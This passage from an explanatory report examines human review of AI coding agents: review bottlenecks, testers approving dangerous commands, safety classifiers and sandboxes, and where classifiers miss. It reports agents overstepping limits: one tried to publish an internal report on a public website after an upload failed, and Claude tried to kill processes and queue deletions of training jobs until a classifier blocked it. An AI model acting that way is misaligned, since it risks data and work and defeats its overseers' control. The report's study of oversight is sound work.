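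The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Reviewers who approve without commenting may also have read the change carefully.

Review became a bottleneck, especially when it was thorough. Before the surge, nine out of ten pull requests with a written human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. This rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more work skip thorough human review rather than by reviewing faster. Its own management had set its only deadline, so it could have accepted fewer pull requests or paid for more reviewing time. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and by April 2026 Claude Code alone cost $856 per developer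 per month.

He and colleagues got the data from the company, which took no part in the analysis. He has since joined Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The company was unusually keen on AI, so most companies would probably see a smaller gain in output.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review. In open-source AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable use of AI. The rate was below 30 per cent for people running fleets of agents, but it had been only about 50 per cent for the same group before such agents were in use.

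### Fewer approvals, or none?

The best evidence against constantly asking people for approval is an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that checks each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

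Adding the testers' review to the classifier would hardly have helped. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 for the classifier alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, though the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect it.

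Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team customers in August. Its rivals have introduced similar checks. OpenAI's Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this has made OpenAI more confident about running long tasks internally without a person approving actions as they happen. GitHub made its version generally available on 26 October, according to Thomas in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*.

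These checks also make mistakes. The software developer Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that Anthropic's classifier let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

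Constant approval requests fail, which is a reason for agents to ask less often and about the right actions. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day. If it asks about 15.8 per cent of them, as Kiro did, the user gets 79 requests and spends 13 minutes answering them at 10 seconds each. If it asks only about irreversible actions, and these are 0.8 per cent of the total, the user gets four requests and can spend three minutes on each in about the same total time.

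Even the companies that are removing approval requests still want people to review some actions. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that low-risk actions should go ahead and higher-risk ones should stop for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to see only high-impact or uncertain actions. In the survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

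A request must also show what the user is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone.

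A person can approve many steps at once by approving a plan, but a plan can't cover what the agent does when something goes wrong. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. A fixed rule requiring approval before data leaves the company would have had the same effect.

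Anthropic argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. That is reasonable, but demanding for the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to do their own work, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences.

### Agent tasks with real deadlines

Some actions in Anthropic's February sample may have had short deadlines. They included cryptocurrency trades, checks on whether systems were running, and responses to fire emergencies, though Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones.

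A language model is too slow for the fastest control loops. Kiro's automatic check of a single action takes a median of one second. Cryptocurrency arbitrage and robot joints need responses within milliseconds, so an agent can at most set targets for the faster programs that control them.

Agents are better suited to deadlines of several seconds to several minutes, when the right response depends on the situation and the person on duty may be asleep or busy. An agent that finds malware on a laptop at night could isolate the laptop before the attacker reaches a second machine. An agent monitoring a new software release could restore the previous version when payments start to fail. In a warehouse, an agent could reroute a robot around a collapsed shelf, while a simple sensor stops the robot if a person steps in front of it.

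The owner can approve narrow, reversible actions in advance, such as taking a laptop off the network. The deadline doesn't justify anything more, because once the laptop is disconnected, the agent can wait for an analyst before it deletes files or closes accounts.

Removing approval can create a deadline, because a person has to veto a harmful action before it does damage, when it could otherwise have waited all night for approval. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran. Without it, a person watching might have had only seconds to react, and someone with four sessions open could easily have been looking at a different one.
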